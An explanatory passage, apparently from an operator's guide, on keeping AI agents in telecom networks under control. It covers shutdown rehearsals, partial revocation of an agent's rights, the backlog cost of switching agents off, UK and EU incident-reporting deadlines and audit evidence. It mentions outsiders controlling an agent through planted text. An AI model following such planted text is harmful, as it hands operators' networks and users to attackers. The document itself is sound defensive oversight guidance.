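Staff who rely on an agent may reasonably hesitate to switch it off. Suppose a help desk has 30 people who each work seven hours a day, and together they must handle 1,200 tickets a day. With an agent's summaries, each ticket takes ten minutes, so the work takes 200 of the 210 available staff hours. Without the summaries, each ticket takes 15 minutes, so the team can handle only 840 tickets and the backlog grows by 360 a day.

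A partial shutdown is often less disruptive than a full one. If an agent with limited execution rights has made a bad change, the operator can revoke those rights but still let it propose changes and help with diagnosis. If the agent may be leaking data, the operator has to revoke its read access too.

Staff also lose skills they don't use. An engineer who has approved an agent's drafts for two years may be slow to write a route filter from scratch at night. Regular manual work, such as one shift a month without the agent, maintains these skills, though those shifts are slower.

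A rehearsal can begin with one agent, in one region, on a quiet morning that everybody knows about. Later ones can come without warning, and at least one should combine the shutdown with a simulated network outage. A central shutdown system that refuses everything when it breaks could remove every agent at once, at the moment staff most want them. Each rehearsal should measure:

- the time from the alarm to the decision, and from the decision to the last request the enforcement point accepted;
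- the number of jobs and sub-agents still running after the third step;
- the backlog after a day, and the time needed to clear it.

If the backlog is intolerable, the operator needs more staff, a list of work it can postpone, or less dependence on the agent, all of which are better than leaving the agent on during a suspected breach.

### Reporting an incident

Under section 105K, which the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added to UK law, a provider must tell Ofcom about certain security compromises "as soon as reasonably practicable". Security compromises include ordinary outages, so a provider must report a serious failure caused by an agent's mistake even if there was no attacker. Under Ofcom's *Guidance for communications providers and operators of essential services*, providers must also report an intruder who has gained the ability to cause a significant failure, even if none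 has occurred. An outsider who controls an agent through planted text could well have that ability.

Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* proposes deadlines for reporting security compromises. A compromise would be critical if, for example, users lost at least 1.5 million hours of service in total. An agent's error that cut off 600,000 subscribers for three hours would meet that threshold, with 1.8 million hours lost. A compromise of any size would also be critical if the press covered it. The consultation closed on 4 August 2026, and Ofcom expected to issue the final version in the autumn, according to CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026). Operators should check the deadlines against that version.

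In the EU, the main law for network incidents is the NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national legislation. Data-protection law adds its own deadlines.

| Incident | Whom to tell | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| UK, critical compromise | Ofcom | 3 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a report (draft) |
| UK, major compromise | Ofcom | 72 hours (draft) |
| UK, moderate compromise | Ofcom | Monthly report (draft) |
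| UK, personal data breach | Information Commissioner | 72 hours |
| EU, significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a final report one month after that |
| EU, personal data breach | National authority | 24 hours under rules for telecoms providers; 72 hours under the general law |

The European Commission proposed relaxing some of the EU's data-breach deadlines in November 2025, so operators should check those too. In the UK, if there is a significant risk of a compromise that could harm users, the provider must also take reasonable steps to tell them what the risk is, what they can do about it and whom to contact.

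### Evidence for a regulator or auditor

Ofcom can ask about departures from the Code of Practice and can also issue assessment notices to check compliance with the law. Missing documents alone can prompt an investigation. Ofcom opened one into Daisy Communications, which trades as O2 Business, on 27 November 2026 over missing assessments of security compromises, according to Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments*.

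To judge whether an agent is really separate from a critical function, a regulator or auditor can ask for:

- the agent's access level for that function, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible;
- the latest search for indirect paths, with the firewall rules;
- dated results of the direct tests, including failures and repairs;
- a comparison of live changes with approvals;
- timings from the last shutdown rehearsal and the last restored backup.

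If an auditor picks 60 changes at random and finds an approval for every one, up to about 5% of all changes could still be unapproved, by the same formula as for clean trials. Software can check every change against the approvals, so the auditor should ask for that full comparison and use the sample to check that the software works. The auditor can also choose a forbidden request, watch an engineer send it with the agent's credential, and then check the log for the refusal.
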